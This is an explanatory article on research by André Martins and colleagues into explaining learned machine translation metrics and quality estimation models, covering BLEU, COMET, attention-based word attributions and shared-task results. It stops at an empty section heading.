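# André Martins on Explaining Learned Machine Translation Metrics and Quality Estimates

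## What is a learned translation metric, and why explain its scores?

Machine translation metrics are programs that score the quality of automatic translations. Developers use them to choose between systems, and translation companies use them to decide which outputs need a human editor. For most of the past two decades researchers relied on metrics that count the words a translation shares with a human one. Newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Their scores match human judgments more closely, but come without an explanation. André F. T. Martins, a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, has worked with colleagues there and at Unbabel, a Lisbon translation company, on ways to find which words in a translation account for its score.

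### Counting shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the best-known metric of the older kind. It compares a translation with a reference, meaning a human translation of the same source sentence, and counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that the two have in common:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a translation shorter than its reference, because a system could otherwise score well by leaving out the difficult parts.

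*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) includes a Romanian sentence with a machine translation into English. A correct English version is "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." The machine produced "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." If we use the correct version as the reference and ignore capitals and punctuation, 6 of the machine's 10 words match, as do 3 of its 9 two-word runs and 1 of its 8 three-word runs ("on 20 August"). None of its 7 four-word runs match, so p₄ is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

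Researchers avoid the zeros by smoothing the counts or by computing BLEU over a whole test set, but BLEU still doesn't account for how much an error changes the meaning. Using "started" for "began" and "Austria" for "Austrians" counts as one missed word each, although only the second changes whom the troops pursue. The harmless change even loses more matches among longer runs of words, because "began" would have completed the four-word run "Serbian troops began pursuing", while "Austrians" would have added no matching run of two words or more. Rei (2024) reports in *Robust, Interpretable and Efficient MT Evaluation with Fine-tuned Metrics* that BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human judgements in its early days. Modern systems translate less word for word, and Rei argues that overlap counts no longer reliably identify the better system.

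### Learning from human ratings

A learned metric replaces the counting rule with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Most of its training data are direct assessments (DA), in which a rater sees a source sentence and its translation and rates the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. In the version that Fomicheva and colleagues used, 51 to 70 means an understandable translation with a few errors and 91 to 100 means a perfect one, though the raters do not see the numbers. The method is quick, and raters need little training.

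Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower but more informative. Experts mark each stretch of text that contains an error, name the error's type and grade its severity. In Google's variant, as Rei describes it, a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty, a major error adds 5, and a translation so poor that the expert can barely understand it adds 25. Unlike a DA rating, an MQM annotation therefore records where a translation goes wrong.

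Ricardo Rei, Craig Stewart, Ana Farinha and Alon Lavie introduced COMET, the metric at the centre of this work, at Unbabel in 2020. Martins co-authored later versions from 2021. COMET starts from XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. This network, already trained on text in many languages, turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. COMET therefore does not treat "started" and "began" as a plain mismatch, and it can compare a Romanian source with its English translation.

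The computation then runs in four steps:

1. XLM-R encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately.
2. A pooling layer condenses the word vectors of each text into one sentence vector.
3. COMET combines the three sentence vectors, partly by multiplying them element by element and taking absolute differences.
4. A final set of layers turns the result into a score.

During training, the developers adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between this score and the human rating. The 2022 version learned from 1,027,155 direct assessments in 36 language pairs, with between 3,999 (French–German) and 126,947 (Chinese–English) per pair. Each assessment rates a whole sentence without marking which words are wrong, so if COMET has learned to locate errors, it has done so indirectly.

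Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation using the source text but no reference. References exist for test sets but not for the new text that customers send in. Rei describes the usual arrangement, in which a QE model scores each output of a deployed system and the company passes weak translations to a human editor. If the model scores a bad translation too high, the customer can receive it unedited.

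### Better agreement, hidden reasons

*The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023), on which Martins is the last-named author, compared several metrics with expert MQM scores from WMT 2021, the yearly machine translation conference. The figures below are Pearson correlations at segment level, with one score per sentence; 1 would be perfect linear agreement and 0 none. The middle column shows UniTE, a second learned metric, which can take in the translation together with the source, the reference or both in one pass. Here it saw only the translation and the source, although its training included references.

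| Test set | BLEU | UniTE, source only | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 0.077 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| English–German, TED talks | 0.151 | 0.311 | 0.329 |
| English–Russian, news | 0.153 | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| English–Russian, TED talks | 0.154 | 0.239 | 0.308 |
| Chinese–English, news | 0.215 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| Chinese–English, TED talks | 0.155 | 0.244 | 0.307 |

COMET's correlation is between two and almost four times BLEU's. UniTE also correlates better than BLEU, even without a reference translation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages BLEU, which suits whole test sets better than single sentences, and COMET's correlations are still modest. A correlation of 0.297 means a straight-line fit on COMET's scores accounts for about 9% of the variation in the experts' scores. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from disagreement among people. In Fomicheva and colleagues'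 2021 data, raters' sentence scores correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.81 on average, depending on the language pair.

Anyone can check a BLEU score by listing the matching words and redoing the sum. COMET has 581 million parameters, and even the score itself is hard to interpret. In one example from Rei and colleagues, the source is "It was Einstein's great general theory of relativity", and the German translation amounts to "It was Einstein's great general researches before relativity theory". COMET gave it 0.6692. The average for English–German was 0.856, and 0.6692 falls at the 5th percentile, though it might look decent on its own. The score also doesn't show that the problem is "researches before".

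Rei and colleagues conjecture that worries about trust and interpretability may help explain why many researchers still use overlap metrics. Habit and speed could also explain this. Rei's thesis lists being lightweight as one of BLEU's remaining merits.

### Martins and the case for transparency

Martins completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and Instituto Superior Técnico in 2012, and joined Unbabel as head of research in 2015. From 2018 to 2023 he led DeepSPIN, a language processing project funded by the European Research Council, with Unbabel as a partner. In May 2025 he was still Unbabel's vice president of AI research. That August, TransPerfect (2025), a larger translation company, announced that it had bought Unbabel. That autumn, Técnico's *André Martins participates in the session* (2025) described him as a professor in its Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering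 and a researcher at Instituto de Telecomunicações, and gave no current post at Unbabel. In June 2026 Técnico listed him as a winner of a University of Lisbon scientific award.

His public statements on transparency are mostly short. Martins, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSPIN*, name making neural networks "more interpretable to humans" as a key objective. The slides of a university lecture, Martins, Melo and colleagues (2021), *Responsible AI*, present explainability, along with uncertainty and fairness, as a way "to enhance trust in models". Martins wrote parts of the project's final report to the European Union, CORDIS's *Deep Learning for Structured Prediction in Natural Language Processing*, in the first person. The report includes *The Inside Story* among the work meant to clarify how translation systems fail.

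In the abstract of his 2025 talk *xCOMET, Tower, EuroLLM*, Martins praised a later metric for highlighting and classifying errors alongside its score, "thus enriching the quality assessment". On this view, the explanation is part of the metric's output, and a user learns more from a score with marked errors than from a score alone. Knowing how the network reached the score is a separate benefit, and a metric could provide either one without the other.

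Martins (2023) touched on this difference in an earlier talk, *I apologize for any confusion*. He observed that users often find large language models capable of explaining their decisions "in convincing ways", and argued that such models were still very limited. The talk was about chatbots, but a convincing explanation of a metric's score can also be wrong.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

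Researchers call an explanation plausible if it agrees with what a human would point to, and faithful if it reflects how the model computed its output. The explanations here come from attribution methods, which give each input word a number for its importance to the score.

Another example in *The Inside Story* shows the difference between the two qualities. A German translation renders "grabbing a bite to eat" too literally, with the verb "griffen", and the expert marked that word as the only major error. COMET gave the sentence a low score of 0.68, but the attribution method highlighted other words. The highlighting fails to explain what is wrong with the translation, though it may correctly explain COMET's score, because COMET may have based the low score on the wrong words. Rei and colleagues call the score faithful to the explanation on the ground that the two fit together. A proper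 check would go further, for example by replacing the highlighted words to see whether the score changes.

For the opposite case, suppose an engineer attached a separate error detector to COMET and presented its output as the explanation. The highlights might match the experts' marks almost perfectly without revealing anything about COMET.

Fomicheva and colleagues aimed to measure plausibility. They also hoped their shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same data, would help explain how metrics arrive at their predictions, but agreement with annotators is not enough to establish that. *The Inside Story* uses the same kind of measurement, so its results are direct evidence about plausibility and, at most, indirect evidence about faithfulness.

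### Measuring agreement with human marks

Both studies treat an explanation as a ranking of words and test whether the wrong words come near the top. For the Serbian sentence, three annotators highlighted the words that explained their rating. All three chose "withdrawal", two chose "Austria" and "in", and one chose "20" and "August". A majority vote leaves "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" marked. Labels derived automatically from the corrected version are much cruder, since they count every word as an error because the correction changes the word order.

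Now suppose that an attribution method gives the ten words the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Rank | Word | Marked by the majority | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | withdrawal | yes | 0.90 |
| 2 | Austria | yes | 0.80 |
| 3 | pursuing | no | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | no | 0.50 |
| 5 | in | yes | 0.40 |
| 6 | August | no | 0.35 |
| 7 | started | no | 0.30 |
| 8 | troops | no | 0.20 |
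| 9 | on | no | 0.15 |
| 10 | Serbian | no | 0.10 |

Recall at top-K sets K to the number of words the annotators marked, which is 3 here. The three highest-ranked words are "withdrawal", "Austria" and "pursuing". The annotators marked two of these, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67.

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Three marked and seven unmarked words make 21 pairs. "Withdrawal" and "Austria" each rank above all seven unmarked words, and "in" ranks above five, but below "pursuing" and "20". The marked word therefore ranks higher in 19 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.90. If "in" dropped to last place, recall would stay at 0.67, but AUC would fall to 14/21, also 0.67.

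The two measures have different chance levels. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 for any sentence, but their expected recall equals the share of marked words, here 0.3. Across the Romanian–English test set, random scores gave an AUC of 0.52 and a recall of 0.19. A recall of 0.4 can therefore be a respectable result, even though an AUC of 0.4 is worse than guessing.

Fomicheva and colleagues compute each measure sentence by sentence and then average, because attribution scores from different sentences are not on the same scale. They leave out translations that the annotators considered perfect, which reduces the Romanian–English set from 1,000 sentences to 665. The evaluation therefore doesn't test whether an attribution method can detect if a sentence contains an error, or how many, although an editor reading a new translation would not know this in advance.

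## Can a quality score be explained by pointing to the wrong words?

A person who gives a translation a low mark can justify it by pointing to the mistakes. In 2021 Marina Fomicheva, Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn, Wei Zhao, Steffen Eger and Yang Gao ran a shared task on whether quality estimation models could justify their scores in the same way. Each entry to the task, held at Eval4NLP, a workshop on evaluating language technology, had to score translations and rank their words by how much they lowered the score. If this worked, developers might no longer need separate error detectors, which learn from expensive data with a label on every word.

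### The 2021 task

The test set covered Estonian–English, Romanian–English, Russian–German and German–Chinese. Teams could train on 7,000 rated sentences for each of the two pairs with English. The other two pairs had no training data, so systems had to apply what they had learned from other languages.

Three annotators worked on each of the English pairs and up to four on each of the others. They highlighted the wrong words in the translation and also the source words behind the errors, which let them record omissions. Fomicheva and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.42, for the Estonian source words, to 0.67, for the English translations from Romanian. An earlier study of MQM annotation had found only 0.25 to 0.34. So the highlights were fairly consistent by the standards of the field, though annotators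 still often marked different words.

Six teams took part. They could enter a constrained track, which allowed no word-level supervision, or an unconstrained track, which allowed them to train on word labels.

### Finding blame in attention weights

One entry came from Marcos Treviso, Nuno Guerreiro, Ricardo Rei and Martins, who describe it in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2021). For the constrained track, they trained a model on sentence ratings alone and then searched inside it for signs of which words were wrong.

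The model uses XLM-R, the encoder in COMET, but processes the source and the translation together. XLM-R has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads. For every word, a head distributes weights adding up to 1 over all the words in the two sentences. It then updates the word's vector with information from the others in proportion to those weights. With 24 × 16 = 384 heads, there are 384 possible rankings of the words. The team obtained each ranking as follows:

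1. Run the model on the source and the translation.
2. For each word, average the attention weights that it receives from all the words.
3. Multiply this average by the length, or norm, of the word's value vector, which holds the information that the head passes on from that word.
4. Add up the results for the pieces of a word, because XLM-R splits many words into several pieces.

For one head, the importance of word j is therefore

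importance(j) = average attention to j × ‖vⱼ‖

where vⱼ is the value vector. The norm matters because a large weight on a short vector contributes little. To take invented numbers, a word with an average weight of 0.30 and a vector of length 0.5 gets 0.15, while a word with a weight of only 0.10 and a vector of length 4 gets 0.40.

Most heads were poor at identifying errors. With plain attention weights on the Romanian–English validation data, AUC for the words of the translation ranged from around 0.4 to 0.79, and many heads were close to the chance level of 0.5. The best heads were concentrated in layers 18 and 19. Head 3 of layer 18 reached 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the average of all the heads in that layer. Multiplying its attention weights by the norm raised its AUC to 0.81.

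### Attention compared with other methods

Treviso and colleagues tried several other ways to rank the words, all with XLM-R as the encoder. The results below are for the translation side of the same Romanian–English data.

| Method | How it ranks words | AUC | Recall at top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × norm | attention weight times length of value vector | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Attention | attention weight alone | 0.79 | 0.61 |
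| Gradient × attention | sensitivity of the score to the output of the attention heads | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | sensitivity of the score to each word's vector, added up from a zero vector to the real one | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Leave-one-out | change in the score after masking one word | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| LIME | weights of a simple linear model fitted to the scores of altered sentences | 0.59 | 0.33 |
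| Rationalizer | an added component that learns to select the words from which the model computes its score | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The comparison favours attention somewhat, because the team reported each method's best result on this data, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than the best of a few. They could choose from 384 attention heads, but from only about 25 layers for the gradient methods and a single ranking for LIME. This can't fully explain attention's lead, since the plain average over layer 18 was chosen from only 24 layers and, at 0.74, still beats integrated gradients and LIME.

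A more serious problem is that the table measures only plausibility, meaning agreement with human marks. LIME and leave-one-out change the input and record what happens to the score, so they test the model's behaviour directly. Their low agreement with human marks may partly reflect a model that doesn't respond to wrong words as a person would. Deletion is also an awkward test for translations because removing a mistranslated word leaves a gap instead of repairing the sentence, and the score may fall for that reason.

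The rationalizer came last, close to chance, although Treviso and colleagues describe this family of methods as arguably more faithful than attention. They say attention weights give plausible but not always faithful explanations. The winning method may therefore be the best at finding errors but not at explaining how the model arrived at its score.

### The official results

For the final entry, the team averaged rankings from models with different encoders. The table gives the official AUC for words in the translations. The organisers produced the LIME baseline by applying LIME to an existing quality estimation model.

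| Entry | Word labels in training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | synthetic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, unconstrained | from human corrections | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | none | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| LIME baseline | none | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random | none | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

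NICT-Kyoto, a team from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, was the overall winner. *Error Identification for Machine Translation with Metric Embedding and Attention* (Rubino, Fujita and Marie, 2021) describes how the team produced word labels without annotators. They machine-translated large collections of text that already had human translations, compared the two versions and labelled the words that didn't match as errors. This gave them between 19.5 and 42.1 million training sentences per language pair. The team entered the constrained track, even though its model had learned from word labels.

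The Lisbon team came first among the entries that used no word labels in training. But on Russian–German, an entry from the Technical University of Darmstadt matched it on words in the translation and beat it on words in the source. The Darmstadt method treated a word as suspect if it aligned poorly with the other sentence.

In the Serbian sentence, the Lisbon entry gave its highest scores to "Austria" and "withdrawal", two of the three words that most annotators had marked. A sentence-level model can evidently contain a good deal of information about where the errors are. Training on word labels still worked better, so a developer who only wants to find errors would do better to train a detector on them. Word labels raised the Lisbon team's own AUC by 0.10 on Estonian–English and 0.06 on Romanian–English, and NICT-Kyoto's synthetic labels put it 0.18 ahead of the constrained Lisbon entry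 on Russian–German.

The two reports give conflicting results for German–Chinese. Treviso and colleagues write that their entry without word labels beat the one that used them, and they take this as a promising sign for explanation methods. Fomicheva and colleagues list almost the same figures with the two tracks swapped, so that the entry with word labels has the higher AUC and the lower recall. That would leave little support for Treviso and colleagues' conclusion.

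### The 2022 task and its stricter rule

WMT took over the task in 2022 and extended it to nine language pairs. The rules of *Task 2* barred teams from training models to predict word errors with any word-level labels, "natural or synthetic", which ruled out the approach NICT-Kyoto had used. Recall at top-K became the main measure.

Only three teams entered. The Lisbon team submitted rankings for all nine pairs, Huawei for eight and the University of Tehran for two. Chrysoula Zerva, Ricardo Rei, José de Souza, Duarte Alves and Martins co-wrote both the Lisbon entry and the organisers' report, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022), so they were judging a contest in which they also competed. The risk of bias was limited, because a program computed the scores and the organisers released the labels and all the submissions. The choice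 of measure made little difference. Average precision, a secondary measure, ranks the teams identically, and AUC would have changed only one result, making Huawei the winner for English–Japanese.

### Sensitivity to the score, or similarity to the source

The Lisbon team's new system was CometKiwi, a quality estimation model built on COMET's software. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, changed the 2021 formula by replacing the value vector with its gradient:

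importance = A × ‖∇V‖₂

A stands for the attention weights of one head and V for its value vectors. The gradient ∇V measures how much a small change in those vectors would affect the final score. A word now ranks high if it receives much attention and the score is sensitive to the information that the head takes from it. The 2021 version measured only how much information passed through the head, whether or not it affected the score, so there is more reason to treat the new formula's rankings as an explanation of the score.

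The team's other addition, Head Mix, changes the model itself. The 2021 model learned one weight for each layer. With Head Mix it also learns a weight for each head:

mix = λ Σ_ℓ β_ℓ Σ_h γ_ℓh H_ℓh

Here H_ℓh is the output of head h in layer ℓ, β_ℓ is the weight of the layer, γ_ℓh is the weight of the head within its layer, and λ sets the overall scale. The layer weights add up to 1, as do the head weights within each layer. In the sparse version, many of these weights can be exactly zero, so the model does not use those heads. Large weights might then show which heads to use for an explanation.

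Rei and colleagues tested these changes on held-out development data. The figures below are averages of AUC, average precision and recall, with InfoXLM, which is related to XLM-R, as the encoder.

| Method | Five pairs with DA ratings | Three pairs with MQM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × norm (2021) | 0.562 | 0.510 |
| Attention × gradient norm | 0.563 | 0.524 |
| The same with sparse Head Mix | 0.569 | 0.515 |
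| Attention × gradient norm, several heads averaged | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| The same with sparse Head Mix | 0.595 | 0.547 |

The gradient made almost no difference on the DA pairs and a small difference on the MQM pairs. Head Mix helped slightly on DA and hurt on MQM. Averaging several good heads gave the largest gain.

Huawei's method was much simpler. Tao, Su and colleagues (2022), in *CrossQE*, took the word vectors from the encoder of their sentence-level model and compared each word of the translation with every word of the source. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction. The word's risk of being wrong is the negative of its best match:

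risk(t) = −max cos(t, s), over all source words s

This calculation does not use the score. Tao and colleagues would get the same ranking if they discarded the layers that turn the vectors into a score, so it is hard to regard the ranking as an explanation of the score. The method could also miss errors of overly literal translation. For example, the mistaken "withdrawal" in the Serbian sentence closely matches the Romanian "retragere". Even so, Huawei beat the Lisbon team on two of the eight pairs that both entered.

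### Results measured against chance

The table shows recall at top-K on the 2022 test sets. The last column subtracts the random baseline from the Lisbon result.

| Language pair | Lisbon | Huawei | LIME | Random | Lisbon's gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.286 |
| English–Russian | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.242 |
| English–German | 0.365 | 0.252 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.241 |
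| English–Czech | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.417 | 0.363 | 0.198 |
| English–Marathi | 0.317 | 0.280 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| English–Japanese | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.336 | 0.130 |
| Khmer–English | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.100 |
| English–Yoruba | 0.234 | no entry | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.090 |
| Pashto–English | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.058 |

The Lisbon team had the highest recall on seven of the nine language pairs. With many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Zerva and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one. This left the team as sole winner on four pairs: English–Russian, English–German, Chinese–English and English–Yoruba. It had no rival on Yoruba, so its record against Huawei was three clear wins, two losses and three results with no significant difference. All three clear wins were on the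 pairs with MQM labels.

The Lisbon method improved more on chance for Chinese–English than for Khmer–English, although its raw score was lower, at 0.379 compared with 0.665. In the development data, 55% of the words in the Khmer–English translations were wrong, compared with 2% for Chinese–English, and a random ranking of the Khmer–English words already finds 0.565 of the errors. The gain over chance was therefore 0.100 for Khmer–English and 0.286 for Chinese–English. Khmer–English also leaves less room for improvement, but even allowing for this, the method did better on Chinese–English, where it covered 32% of the distance from chance to a perfect result, compared with 23% on Khmer–English.

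Zerva and colleagues suggest that models with better sentence scores also locate errors better, because the winning systems did well on both sentence scores and word rankings for Khmer–English and badly on both for English–Yoruba. Measured against chance, however, the winners' gains in word ranking on the two pairs are much closer, at 0.12 and 0.09. The Lisbon model's results on Chinese–English count against the suggestion. Its sentence scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ones, its lowest on any pair, yet its word rankings showed the largest gain. The two results are not fully comparable, since the word rankings cover only translations with errors, but they suggest that a model can contain good information about errors without using it well in the score.

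LIME failed again. Its recall was higher than random ranking's on five language pairs, but significantly so only on English–Czech and English–Japanese. On the three MQM pairs and Yoruba, its AUC was between 0.39 and 0.44, so it tended to rank correct words as more suspect than wrong ones. A poor scoring model can't fully account for this, because on English–German the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.37. Zerva and colleagues concluded that using a general-purpose method such as LIME on a reasonably good model may not give plausible explanations.

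### How much the method depends on word labels

Rei and colleagues describe the 2022 task as unsupervised, and their models for it learned only from sentence ratings. But the team chose the heads by comparing their rankings with human word labels. For 2022 it averaged the five heads and layers that agreed best with the labels in the development data, about 500 sentences per language pair. The 2021 entry had used labels in the same way. An example in IST-Unbabel's published code compares head 3 of layer 18 with the correct word tags. The 2022 rule prohibited training a model on such labels to predict errors directly, and choosing among heads that were already trained arguably complies with it. The method still needs some word labels, though far fewer than training a detector would.

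This is hard to avoid because attention weights and norms are never negative. A high value shows that a word has a large influence in a head, but not whether it counts for or against the translation. One head may give high values to errors and another to names or punctuation. The labels allowed the team to tell these heads apart.

Yoruba is the closest thing to a test without labels, because the teams had no development data for it and didn't know in advance it would be included. The Lisbon team used the heads it had chosen most often for the other languages. Its recall was 0.234, compared with 0.144 for random ranking, so the choice carried over to some extent. Useful heads also seem not to be specific to one language pair. In the 2021 results, head 2 of layer 19 reached an AUC of 0.81 on Romanian–English and 0.74 on Estonian–English. How much the missing labels lowered recall on Yoruba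 is hard to tell, because the annotators also agreed less on that language, with a kappa of 0.38. Rei and colleagues suggest that the Head Mix weights could help choose heads for such languages, but leave this for further research.

The team picked the heads whose rankings looked most like human judgments from among hundreds, so the resemblance is no evidence that the model as a whole judges translations as people do. The gradient norm ties the 2022 rankings more closely to the score, but neither entry reports a direct test, which would be to disable the chosen heads and see whether the scores of bad translations change.

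## What does COMET rely on when it scores a translation?

The shared tasks dealt with models that use no reference. COMET normally uses one, and Rei and colleagues wrote *The Inside Story* because hardly anyone had tried to explain metrics of that kind. They hypothesized that such metrics build a sentence score from information about individual words, including the errors that experts mark, and tested this by comparing word rankings with MQM annotations.

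### Separate and joint encoding

COMET and UniTE both use XLM-R. UniTE encodes the texts together, so attention can carry information between them, and the vector of a translated word may reflect whether the reference contains a counterpart. COMET encodes the texts separately and compares only the resulting sentence vectors.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe that comparison. The network averages the word vectors of each text, which gives h for the translation, s for the source and r for the reference. The scoring layers then receive

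x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and the semicolons join the parts end to end. The reference contributes to three parts and the source to two, because the developers left out s itself. Adding it had helped on only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They also expected the most important information to come from the reference. The two remaining parts that involve the source did improve agreement with human ratings.

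For a fair comparison, Rei and colleagues trained their own UniTE on the same ratings as COMET. The two networks are similar in size, and their scores correlate about equally well with expert scores. Differences between their explanations therefore probably come from how the networks combine the texts.

### Four ways to rank the words

The team applied four attribution methods:

- **Word alignment** is Huawei's 2022 method, extended to references. A word is suspect if it has no close match in the reference, the source or both.
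- **Gradient norm** measures how strongly a small change in a word's vector would affect the score.
- **Attention** measures how much attention a word receives, averaged over five selected heads.
- **Attention × gradient** also takes the score's sensitivity into account, as in CometKiwi.

The annotations came from WMT 2021 and cover 46,890 translations of news and TED talks, from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. The results don't cover languages with little training data because good MQM annotations for them did not exist, a limit that Rei and colleagues acknowledge. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues have since published human ratings for six Indian languages in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025). Their annotators scored whole translations for adequacy and fluency, so these ratings can't show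 whether an explanation identifies the incorrect words.

Each cell below gives AUC and then recall at top-K, averaged over the three language pairs.

| Method | UniTE, source only | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, both | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment to source | 0.604 / 0.262 | – | – | 0.614 / 0.301 |
| Alignment to reference | – | 0.653 / 0.314 | – | 0.679 / 0.352 |
| Alignment to both | – | – | 0.646 / 0.309 | 0.669 / 0.350 |
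| Gradient norm | 0.576 / 0.221 | 0.609 / 0.261 | 0.606 / 0.257 | 0.582 / 0.250 |
| Attention | 0.620 / 0.254 | 0.653 / 0.301 | 0.659 / 0.342 | 0.608 / 0.268 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.660 / 0.294 | 0.684 / 0.351 | 0.693 / 0.351 | 0.669 / 0.295 |

The paper gives no random baseline for recall. In the 2022 shared task, random rankings scored 0.09 to 0.15 on the same three language pairs, so a recall of 0.35 is probably well above chance. The AUC values are less impressive, since even at 0.693 a correct word ranks above a wrong one in about three of every ten pairs.

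References make the explanations more accurate. With the best method, UniTE's AUC rises from 0.660 with only the source to 0.684 with only the reference, and its recall rises from 0.294 to 0.351. Giving UniTE both the source and the reference raises AUC by another 0.009 but doesn't change recall.

### Why the best method depends on the design

Attention × gradient works best for UniTE, while word alignment works best for COMET. Rei and colleagues attribute this to the two models' designs. UniTE's attention heads can compare a translated word with the reference directly. COMET's heads process only the translation, so they might respond to an odd phrase but can't detect a fluent one that contradicts the reference. The gradient adds some of the missing information because it is computed from a score that depends on the source, translation and reference. Multiplying COMET's attention by the gradient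 raises its AUC from 0.608 to 0.669.

For COMET, alignment has a higher average AUC than attention × gradient only because of Chinese–English, where it reaches 0.696 against 0.633. Attention × gradient has the higher AUC on English–German (0.710 against 0.694) and English–Russian (0.662 against 0.647). Alignment has the higher recall on all three pairs.

### Planted errors

Most errors in the MQM data are not critical, so Rei and colleagues also tested the explanations on translations with serious errors. They made these by planting 2,609 errors of four kinds in correct Chinese–English translations, using SMAUG, a tool that Duarte Alves, Martins and others had built.

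| Kind of error | Translations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 978 | "proposed by Vietnam" becomes "proposed by Russia" |
| Negation | 669 | "greatly affect" becomes "greatly benefit" |
| Hallucination | 530 | "Because of the epidemic" becomes "Because we have a lot of friends around during the epidemic" |
| Number | 432 | "July 29" becomes "July 2018" |

The explanations found these errors more easily than ordinary ones, with recall up to nearly 30 percentage points higher for some kinds. Hallucinations were the easiest to find for both metrics. COMET's explanations were weak on negations, names and numbers, and worse than UniTE's, although the two metrics had performed about equally on ordinary errors. UniTE's explanations for wrong numbers improved noticeably when its input included the source as well as the reference.

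The result for hallucinations needs some caution because hallucinations can take up much of the sentence. In the example above, SMAUG also changed the end of the sentence, and about half of the resulting 26 words are new, so a random ranking would find about half of them. In the "Russia" example, the error is one word out of 11, so a random ranking would find it only 9% of the time. Without a random baseline for each kind of error, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the metrics.

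Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET misses small errors because it encodes the texts separately. Two numbers may get similar vectors when they appear in similar sentences, and COMET has no attention between the texts that could reveal the mismatch. Word alignment would then find a close match for the wrong number. The score might also change little, because the sentence vector averages these word vectors. But the experiment compared only the best explanation method for each metric, alignment for COMET and attention × gradient for UniTE, so some of COMET's apparent weakness could come from the alignment method. The team also reported how well the explanations located the planted errors, but not how much the errors lowered the scores.

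### How much wrong numbers and names lower the score

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) had already reported the same weakness. For each English or German sentence, Amrhein and Sennrich generated 100 translations into the other language and used COMET to choose the one most similar to the rest. Some of the chosen translations contained errors that most of the alternatives did not, such as 1980 instead of 1970. When they used BLEU to choose, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

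Amrhein and Sennrich then changed one item at a time in a machine translation and compared it with two human references. The table shows how far the 2020 COMET score fell on average. This version's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

| Change | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Another number | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Another name | 0.212 | 0.173 |
| Another noun | 0.496 | 0.509 |
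| An unrelated sentence | 1.907 | 2.055 |

Replacing a noun lowered COMET's score between four and seven times as much as replacing a number, although a wrong date or dose can matter more to a reader than a wrong noun.

One possible cause was that COMET's training data contained too few errors in numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by retraining it with about 61,000 extra examples that contained such errors and had lower ratings. With the largest reduction in ratings, several kinds of error in numbers and names lowered COMET's score more than the same change to a noun did, but swapping a single digit still lowered it much less. They suspect that XLM-R learns very similar vectors for different numbers and for rare words such as names, and that these vectors are hard to separate in later training.

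This differs from Rei and colleagues' explanation, since UniTE uses XLM-R too. If separate encoding is to blame, UniTE should do better. The available evidence is mixed. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, tested metrics on ACES, a collection of 36,476 examples that each pair a good translation with a wrong one. They report

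τ = (correct choices − wrong choices) / all choices

which is 1 if the metric always scores the good translation higher and 0 if it does so half the time. On a group of errors that includes wrong numbers, dates and names, UniTE reached 0.322. COMET-22 reached 0.461 in the 2022 run but only 0.113 in the 2023 run. According to Rei and colleagues, the 2022 contest entries based on COMET and UniTE were ensembles, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separate encoding.

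### Alignment without a scoring model

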